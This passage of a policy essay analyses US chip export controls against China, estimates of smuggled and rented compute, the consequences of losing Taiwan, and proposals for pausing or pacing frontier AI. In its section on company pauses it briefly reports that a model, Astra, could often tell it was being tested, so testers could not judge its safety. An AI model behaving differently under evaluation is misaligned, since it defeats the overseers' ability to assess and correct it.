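All three arguments assume that democracies would use the power well. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI might escape human control but expecting it to remain an obedient tool when he discusses China. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, list centralised power and threats to privacy among its risks. A government that can decide who gets chips could favour its friends and withhold chips from its critics, and a company with a large share of the world's chips could treat its customers similarly.

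Elections might come too late to prevent this. In Gan's scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, less than half a US presidential term. A president could gain control of far more powerful AI than existed on election day, and voters could not respond until it was in use. People in other countries would have no vote. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. The fact that Chinese companies could also concentrate power does not address his fear.

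Defenders of democratic control can reply that courts, a free press, elections and rival companies make abuse harder in a democracy, while the Chinese Communist Party faces none of these checks. The supply chain also spans several countries, which helps because a US government that turned authoritarian would still need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But this check works slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running for years if ASML and TSMC stopped supplying the United States. Allies could limit how much more computing power an American government got, but they couldn't control how it used the stock it already had, which is the largest in the world.

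Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, protecting privacy in any monitoring, reviewing the list of controlled chips regularly, and giving every control legal safeguards. These rules would make ordinary abuse less likely, but they would not restrain a leader who was willing to break the law and could use AI to replace officials who might refuse to help.

How much democratic control of chip supply lowers the risk of misuse therefore depends on how much safer a democratic lead is than an autocratic one. As a hypothetical example, suppose chip controls raise the chance that democracies lead from 70% to 90%, and that an autocratic lead carries a 20% chance of a catastrophic abuse of power. If a democratic lead carries a 5% chance, the controls lower the overall risk of such abuse from 9.5% to 6.5%. If it carries a 15% chance, they lower the risk only from 16.5% to 15.5%.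 If the controls also raised the chance of a catastrophic war by two percentage points, their benefit would outweigh that harm in the first case but not in the second.

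## How durable democratic control of chip supply is

Any such benefit lasts only as long as the control does. Democracies could lose control if a government relaxes the rules, Chinese companies evade them, China learns to make good chips of its own, or a war or a dispute between allies breaks the supply chain. No single number of years describes how long the control will last, because a government can change a rule in a day but a chip industry takes decades to build.

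### How American rules have changed since 2022

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, tightened the restrictions a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS began judging chips by performance density (computing power per unit of chip area) instead of how fast they exchange data. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to block resale, and restricted more chipmaking tools, apparently to match new Japanese and Dutch rules. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and claimed authority over more goods made outside the United States, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports.

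After that, policy alternated between tightening and loosening. A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. As a result, Chinese-owned companies outside China could receive advanced chips until the Commerce Department closed the gap a year later, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

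In April 2025, the US government began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It allowed sales again in July. In November, it suspended for one year a rule on companies in which blacklisted firms hold at least half the shares. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the suspension was part of trade talks with Beijing. The US has therefore already used at least one export control to bargain with China.

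BIS relaxed its controls most in January 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials by default refused applications to sell China the H200, a chip just below the American frontier. They now consider each application on its merits. Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume that American users receive, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, and buyers must stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) questions whether anyone can enforce these conditions.

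Beijing limited the effect of this relaxation more than Washington did. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip to China.

The new rule of November 2026 was Washington's eighth change of course in under two years. Even a short relaxation can have lasting effects, because chips sold during three lax months will keep running for years after the rules tighten.

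### What the November 2026 rule does

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. Data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand served Chinese customers on five- to seven-year contracts, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that American law allowed such rentals even from data centres in the United States. A "remote access" rule meant to stop the practice abroad took effect on 19 November.

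The rule sets a limit on how much computing power a foreign data centre can provide to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries anywhere. BIS gives each type of chip a performance score, and the limit is 12 million points in total. An H100 scores 15,832, so National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the limit as follows:

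12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Training a model the size of Grok 4 on that many chips would take about 70 years. A customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work over several sites, because data centres that pool their computing power count as one.

Anyone who sells chips to a foreign data centre must now find out who rents computing power there and who owns those customers. If the data centre will not say, BIS presumes that the seller knew about any Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have ninety days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027 according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will review applications case by case and has not said what criteria it will use.

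The rule exempts chips used only to run commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video on a phone. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller reports the shipments. It also makes it harder for Chinese firms to have the chips they design made abroad, which had depended on factories certifying for themselves that a chip was below the legal limit.

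### Whether the government will enforce it

The exemption for recommender systems is one reason for doubt, because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and BIS would have to check which they are doing. ChinaTalk points out that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres for Chinese customers in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a single company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia unless BIS amends it.

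The legal basis for the US rule restricting remote access to AI chips may be weak too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. It also supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law, which would help anyone who challenged the rule in court. BIS now says that its 2023 rules already banned renting out a data centre mainly to Chinese companies.

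Politics may matter more than either problem. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down over an alleged affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is under US criminal investigation on suspicion that chips it bought ended up in China. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. ChinaTalk says the board acted under pressure from Trump, and it now doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule.

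Companies have already reacted. At least two makers of Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia, and bankers paused a $480 million loan for chips that would have served ByteDance. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. Moonshot AI has been looking for computing power in Europe, and industry insiders told Hindustan Times that other Chinese firms hope to rent it there and in the United States through local companies with no obvious ties to China.

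### How many chips China smuggles and rents

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about a third of China's computing power. In the largest known case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company.

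Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling to China in two ways. First, it added up alleged diversions, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised this to a median estimate of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about hidden activity. Epoch AI thinks investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips.

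Published estimates of how much computing power China rents abroad seem to conflict, mostly because they are shares of different totals.

| Estimate | Rented share | Rented compute, in H100-equivalents | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About a fifth | At least 1.2 million | All compute available to Chinese companies |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | A third | 1.2 million | Compute suitable for training frontier models |
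| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | Nearly a quarter | 1 million | 4.6 million in total: Chinese-made, imported, smuggled and rented |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027, projected before the rule | About a third | 2.8 million | 8.8 million in total |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | About 30% | Not given | AI compute available to Chinese companies |

The Institute for Progress's totals come from ServerNews, a Russian trade site that reported the think tank's work in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, and the Hutong figure comes from The Straits Times. ChinaTalk's estimate of a fifth and the Institute for Progress's estimate of a quarter are closer than they look. If 1.2 million is a fifth of China's compute, the total must be at least 6 million, so ChinaTalk counts more rented chips than the Institute for Progress but divides them by a larger total. Hutong's 30% fits better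 with ChinaTalk's narrower count, which leaves out chips in clusters too small for frontier training.

All these figures could be far off. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents and warned that remote access and smuggling made a precise figure impossible. ChinaTalk thought rented chips made up more than a third of the total. The Institute for Progress puts smuggled chips at a further fifth of China's supply, according to Hindustan Times. On the institute's figures, over 40% of China's AI compute comes through channels that Washington has either banned or now requires a licence for.

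### How far the rule would set China back

ChinaTalk has modelled how long the rule would delay Chinese companies' access to frontier compute, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. If the companies reach in June the amount of compute they would have had in March without the rule, the delay is three months. For every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month. Stopping half of the rented compute would therefore cause a delay of five or six months, and stopping nearly all of it would cause a delay of ten months or more.

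That share is also the main uncertainty, accounting for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. The share depends on how BIS interprets the exemption, how many licences it grants and how much computing power reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries.

On the Institute for Progress's figures, a six-month delay in China's compute growth would add only about three weeks to its lag in AI capability. The think tank projects that China's compute will grow 1.9-fold in 2027, so the delay would leave China with about 28% less compute than it would have had, or a little under half a doubling. It puts the American compute advantage at 16-fold and China's lag at 6.5 months, which implies that each doubling corresponds to about 1.6 months of lag. The think tank also estimates that distillation has halved the lag. Without distillation, the delay would add about a month and a half.

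The effects on some companies are much larger than the national average. Moonshot AI rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of those suppliers, and a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best Chinese ones. The rule may therefore reduce the number of Chinese start-ups near the frontier while harming the largest companies much less.

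### What China can make for itself

Huawei makes China's best AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950 performs roughly half as well as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is 3.4 times as powerful as the H100 by the scores in the export rule, so matching one B300 would take about seven Ascend 950s. The gap is smaller when the chips run a finished model, because memory then matters as well as arithmetic. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that three to five Ascends can replace a B300 for this use.

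Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. Each has half the computing power of an H100, so together they would equal about 375,000 H100s, little more than half of what Epoch AI estimates had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that this share will halve in 2027, even if Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

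CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* objects that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only one developer with enough chips to match the best American one, and a government can concentrate chips if it wants to. The paper put the leading American training runs at about 100,000 chips, which China could match. That figure is out of date, since the largest American site had about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, but the objection still partly holds. A fifth of China's 4.6 million would fill such a site. But China's chips are spread across competing companies and other countries, and Huawei's showpiece data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

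**Fabrication.** SMIC, China's leading chip factory operator, makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a CNAS estimate that 26% of SMIC's chips work, against 90% of TSMC's on comparable production lines. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that SMIC aims to increase its advanced production fivefold within two years.

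**Memory** is the tightest constraint on China's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else at its advanced plants. But Huawei cannot turn those processors into finished AI chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun to produce HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese memory production to catch up with demand quickly enough for Huawei to match Nvidia by 2030.

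China is furthest behind in lithography. In 2023 a Shanghai company announced a machine for making much older types of chip, but according to Heffernan nobody has yet put it to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, and that the machine might produce its first working chips between 2028 and 2030. ASML took about five years to get from a prototype to volume production.

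Training frontier models on Chinese chips is harder than running them, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks without failing. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascends, and Alibaba's chief executive says the next Qwen models are training on chips the company designed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If V5 turns out well, it will show that a large training run on Chinese chips is possible, but the chips will still be scarce.

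### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that the US should keep China dependent on American technology, because the controls send Nvidia's customers to Huawei, which can spend their money on developing better chips. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the new restrictions "a huge boost" for Chinese chips in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

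However, Chinese chipmakers are short of manufacturing capacity rather than customers. SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity, so more orders would raise prices but not produce many more chips this year. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* therefore argues that American sales would add to China's total computing power without taking much business from Huawei. Beijing has also been keeping H200s out, so Huawei would have a protected market whatever Washington did.

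Market shares make Chinese progress look faster than it is. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of the Chinese market in 2026, up from 45% in 2025, while shipments of those chips grow 83%. If the share doubles and shipments do not, the whole market must shrink:

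(0.45 × 1.83) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.92

On those figures, China would install about 8% fewer high-end chips than the year before, and most of them would be weaker than the Nvidia chips they replaced. Smuggled chips may make up some of the difference, but a country can still become self-sufficient in this sense by losing its imports.

The critics have a better case over the longer run. High prices help pay for new factories, and engineers who have rewritten their software for Ascends have less reason to go back to Nvidia. The evidence so far suggests that chip controls are speeding up this change in software much more than manufacturing, which depends on tools and memory. It would therefore be risky for Washington to keep chip controls tight but let tool controls weaken, since Chinese chipmakers would then have both guaranteed customers and the means to supply them.

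### What allies can do to the controls

The United States cannot control the supply of chipmaking tools and memory by itself. The Dutch company ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but it still sells some older machines there. Heffernan reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. If the Dutch or Japanese government gave in to commercial pressure, it could help SMIC expand. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press both countries to tighten their export rules.

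In the short term, democratic control of chip supply may now depend most on South Korea. SK hynix and Samsung earn more than four-fifths of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory, the part Huawei lacks. If they could sell it freely to China, Huawei could soon assemble many more chips from processors SMIC already knows how to make. An EUV machine would take years to have a comparable effect, because SMIC would first have to build a production process around it.

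The US government has some hold over Korean companies because they run factories in China that need American tools. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that Samsung and SK hynix, which previously had standing permission to use these tools, must now renew their licences every year. Each renewal gives American officials leverage, but also gives South Korea a reason to resent the arrangement. The December 2024 rule goes further by restricting some foreign-made goods directly. Such rules can make an unwilling ally comply for a while, but an ally that expects more of them has a reason to design its products without American parts.

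### What the loss of Taiwan would mean

Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that TSMC makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. An invasion, a blockade or a severe earthquake could therefore stop production for a long time. American companies would lose their main source of new chips, and the United States would have few advanced chips to withhold from anyone.

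China would not take the lead immediately, because chips already in data centres would keep working. Suppose American cloud companies own 28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 71% of a world total of about 40 million, and China has access to 5 million. Suppose also that all Chinese chipmakers together produce 750,000 a year, twice Huawei's planned output of its latest chip, and increase their output by 80% annually. If the American stock stopped growing, China would catch up during 2031.

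This calculation is rough and probably overstates China's position. Chinese factories depend on foreign tools and spare parts, which allied governments would surely cut off in a war. China would also lose the chips it rents abroad and its supply of smuggled ones. Capturing TSMC's factories would be of limited use without ASML's engineers to maintain the machines. But the calculation does show that the United States, which now adds far more computing power each year than China does, would have to rely on the chips it already had after the loss of Taiwan.

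The controls may also make such a crisis slightly more likely. The Institute for Progress projected that about 65% of China's AI compute in 2027 would still come from chips designed in the United States, most of which TSMC makes. An attack on Taiwan would cut off that supply, so Beijing has less to lose from attacking if the controls keep those chips out of China. TSMC and Samsung have reportedly begun to pause shipments of chips designed by ByteDance and Baidu because of the November rule, and these pauses further reduce China's stake in Taiwan's factories. War would harm China so much in other ways, though, that chips are unlikely to decide whether it attacks.

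### How long experts expect the advantage to last

The estimates run from 2027 to beyond 2036, depending on what China has to achieve.

| Who, and when | What they expect | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triolo, December 2026 | A test of whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at near-Western performance | 2027 |
| UBS, late 2026 | Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors | 2028 |
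| Reuters, December 2025 | First working chips from a Chinese EUV machine | 2028–2030 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Tighter controls would widen the American lead for three to five years | 2029–2031 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's | Until at least 2030 |
| Hindustan Times, November 2026 | China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips | 2036 or later |

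Even if the UBS forecast reported by Hindustan Times came true, that alone would not end the democracies' advantage, since China could be supplying its own market with chips that are scarce and several years out of date. A country ten years behind may not need ten years to catch up, because it can use methods that others have already worked out, but the leaders will keep advancing too. If the allies keep their controls on tools and memory and Taiwan's factories keep running, democracies will probably still make most of the world's AI computing power in 2030, and quite possibly in 2035. Washington could give away much of that advantage sooner by allowing the chips to be sold to China.

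## What a pause would do to the competition and to chip control

Selling chips to China is one way for the United States to give up its advantage, and stopping work on frontier AI while China continues could be another. How much a pause would weaken the US position depends mainly on whether it includes one company, the United States alone, or both the United States and China.

### One company slows down

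On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but argued that the industry had to slow down enough to get through the coming stage safely. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and has set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal.

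The delay will probably do little to slow dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes that smaller-scale research and development will go on during the delay. Most of a developer's research does not wait for the big training run anyway: final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. When Anthropic starts its run in January, it can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. What it loses is mainly the help that the new model would have given those researchers. If the model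 would have made them 6% faster, having it 42 days late costs this much progress:

42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

The example shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days, though the 6% is invented and the AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that may matter more. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use the model for research into making AI more capable. This wait is shorter than the training delay, but it applies to every new model and keeps the best AI out of the research. Lifland estimates that following the rule throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that makes all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects such a law to delay the automation of AI research by about two months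 and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

A leading model typically keeps first place for seven weeks, so Anthropic risks its own position by delaying for six. It hardly risks the American lead over China, because OpenAI and Google are close behind. The delay doesn't change the number of frontier developers. Control of chips also stays the same, because Anthropic still needs its chips for customers and experiments. If the delay affects China at all, it may be by improving security, which would leave Chinese developers with less to steal.

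Commercial pressure limits how often companies will pause. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The model could often tell that it was being tested, and the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe, but OpenAI still released it. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

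Rivals also have no way to check a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic's own documents give the original and new dates. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus in October. This is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but rivals cannot learn from it how much research is still going on.

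As a remedy, Amodei proposes letting independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this, but Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### How Washington could slow American companies

A law would bind all American companies at once, so none would have to fall behind the others to be careful. The AI Futures Project's four options would affect competition in different ways. They are a full halt, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a limit on each company's risk.

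A full halt would keep American companies in their current order, because those behind could not catch up. If the government instead capped capability, weaker companies could keep improving until they reached the cap, so more developers would have the best permitted models.

Companies required to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research could pass off capability research as safety research. To prevent this, the project proposes making them publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that cheated would then be paying for research that also benefits its competitors. Chinese developers could read the results too, which is a reason to publish only the safety research. The companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because otherwise a customer could do some of their research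 for them.

If developers were banned from using models less than nine months old for AI research, the public could get each model before its developer used it to build the next one. That would help society prepare, but it would also give foreign developers an early chance to copy the best models. The ban would have the largest effect if AI were greatly speeding up AI research and little effect if it were not, so people who doubt that this will happen soon have less reason to oppose the ban.

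A limit on risk is better targeted than a limit on research compute, since a company with stronger safeguards could move faster. But a risk limit relies on assessors' judgement, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit would apply to every company equally. The AI Futures Project originally considered risk limits the best long-term system, but by December 2026 it was arguing against relying on them for now.

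### How long the United States could slow alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This implies that Chinese progress would also slow, to between a third and two-thirds of its previous pace, because China would take about twelve months to close a gap of four to eight months.

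Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, are less optimistic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they think an American pause might gain around six months. That is close to China's current lag, as one would expect if Chinese developers continued at their present speed.

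The effect of a partial slowdown depends even more on what China does. In the table, the United States starts seven months ahead, and each speed is a fraction of the pace both countries kept before the slowdown.

| American speed | China keeps its pace | China slows to three-quarters | China slows to half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete halt | 7 months to catch up | 9 months | 14 months |
| Half | 14 months | 28 months | Never |
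| Three-quarters | 28 months | Never | Never, and the lead grows |

ChinaTalk argues that a pause would slow Chinese developers down whether or not they wanted to slow down, because they make much of their progress by following American developers. It compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers.

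These figures fit the AI Futures Project's estimate fairly well. If the United States stopped, China would take about six or seven months to catch up, assuming existing American work remained as useful to it as before, or closer to 13 or 14 months if that work immediately became useless. The actual time should fall in between, since Chinese developers could keep learning from the last American models for a while but would get no new ones.

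ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government restricts inputs to AI research, such as compute or the use of AI to do the research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a large cut in compute slows progress less than one might expect.

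The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of the American compute advantage adds about 3.25 months to the American lead, and that distillation halves the resulting lead. The table uses these estimates to give a rough calculation of how the lead would change if American companies cut the compute they spend on capability research.

| Cut in research compute | Remaining advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead after distillation |
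| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| One half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Nine-tenths | 1.6-fold | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The last row roughly matches the AI Futures Project's example, which would leave companies 5% of their compute for capability research. By comparison, OpenAI spent about half its compute on research and development in 2025. The United States would still be ahead, but by too little to measure reliably. The calculation gives the eventual lead but not how soon it would be reached, and it assumes that Chinese companies would not spend more in response.

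The second kind of slowdown is a delay in releasing finished models, which the US government could require for safety testing. Suppose following American developers saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies start delaying each release by another six months. Chinese developers would then have to wait six months longer to follow each model. The gap between the two countries' released models may hardly change, while the gap between their best models, including unreleased ones, may stay the same or even grow.

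Delaying a model's release does not slow AI research inside the companies. Developers could use the model to build its successor while the public and foreign competitors waited, so the delay protects their lead over those competitors without giving people much more time before dangerous AI exists. Chinese spies could still steal research secrets or unreleased models.

### Objections to slowing alone

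David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead, 80,000 Hours reports. ChinaTalk's argument partly addresses this concern, because slowing American research for several months need not shorten the lead by as many months. On the calculation above, halving research compute would shorten it by less than two months, though even that may seem too much to someone who shares Sacks's view.

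Chinese companies might also slow down less than ChinaTalk expects. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's new defences already stop most distillation, these companies are learning less from American models, so an American slowdown would affect them less. In that case, the United States should first gain a longer lead but would lose it more quickly during the slowdown. Evidence on distillation is scarce, and ChinaTalk's estimate covers several other ways of following American companies that are even harder to measure.

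A slowdown could also end in a dangerously close race. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. By then, however, the United States would have used up the lead that would have let it be careful later. It would have the incentive Armstrong and colleagues describe to cut precautions, and both countries would have more capable AI than they do today. The plan also requires someone to notice in time that China has caught up. But Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

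The AI Futures Project reasonably replies that racing may not preserve the lead either. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could steal it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security might therefore leave the United States further ahead when it matters most. The argument depends on security work being faster than research, and it supports slowing down only until the companies are secure.

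The government might also never consider the lead large enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China makes people treat almost any Chinese strength, relevant or not, as a sign that China is catching up. The need to get further ahead first could then become a permanent excuse for not regulating AI.

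Trump's rejection of the slowdown fits this pattern. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Altman and Musk had both backed Amodei's September essay within hours, but neither had defended the proposal by the time Grech wrote a few days later. A slowdown that requires a new law is therefore unlikely soon, however well it might work.

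Beijing has denounced Amodei's plan. It would probably see a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls as a way to keep China behind, and might respond by spending more on AI. ChinaTalk's argument does not depend on Beijing's cooperation, because Chinese companies cannot copy models that do not exist. But more spending could partly make up for having fewer new models to copy.

### What an American slowdown would do to the developers and the chips

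A long American halt would increase the number of developers at the frontier. At least nine companies have released models no more than a year behind the best. If American companies stopped for a year, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI might all catch up. A future agreement would then have to include more companies, in two countries that do not trust each other. A slowdown that preserved most of the American lead would avoid this.

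Chip controls would become more important, because restricting Chinese compute would be one of the few ways to lengthen the American lead over China without faster American research. Amodei's second essay supports three bills on chips and chipmaking tools: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also recommend extending the lead, to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations. They want the US government to prepare for pacing but are not certain that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

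A slowdown could also weaken support for export controls. If American companies bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have more to sell elsewhere and a stronger reason to lobby for access to the Chinese market. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute for customers make this less likely, because companies would still need many chips to run existing models. A halt that shrank the whole industry would put much more pressure on the controls.

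### Why the two countries might both stop

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith says he thinks the race between the United States and China may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, but needs to trust the other to do so. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

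In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction. If its rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. When the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush as well, since winning is safer and gives it more power. But suppose the rival waits. Let a surviving world that the country dominates be worth 1 to it, extinction 0 and a world that neither dominates *m*. Rushing is then worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × *m*, so waiting is better if:

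*m* > 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56

A country would stop if it valued a shared world more than 56% as much as a world it dominated. But if its leaders thought rushing carried only a 5% chance of extinction and waiting carried 1%, the threshold would rise to 96%. Convincing leaders of the danger may therefore matter as much as convincing them that the other side will keep its word. Carlsmith points out that a government with mistaken beliefs about the risk might race no matter what its rival did.

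Lifland recommends that the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This makes sense in a stag hunt, because an early sign of restraint can change what the other side expects. But it is risky, because Beijing could use the time to catch up while the talks dragged on.

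### What an agreement would need from chip control

The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing can gain at most about a year if China does not slow down too, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Countries in such an agreement would need a way to check that nobody was cheating. In his second essay, Amodei mentions that the White House and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this does not let either side inspect the other's chips.

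Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would do so. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. Other countries would join, voluntarily or under pressure. The agreement would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. Its main limits are:

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
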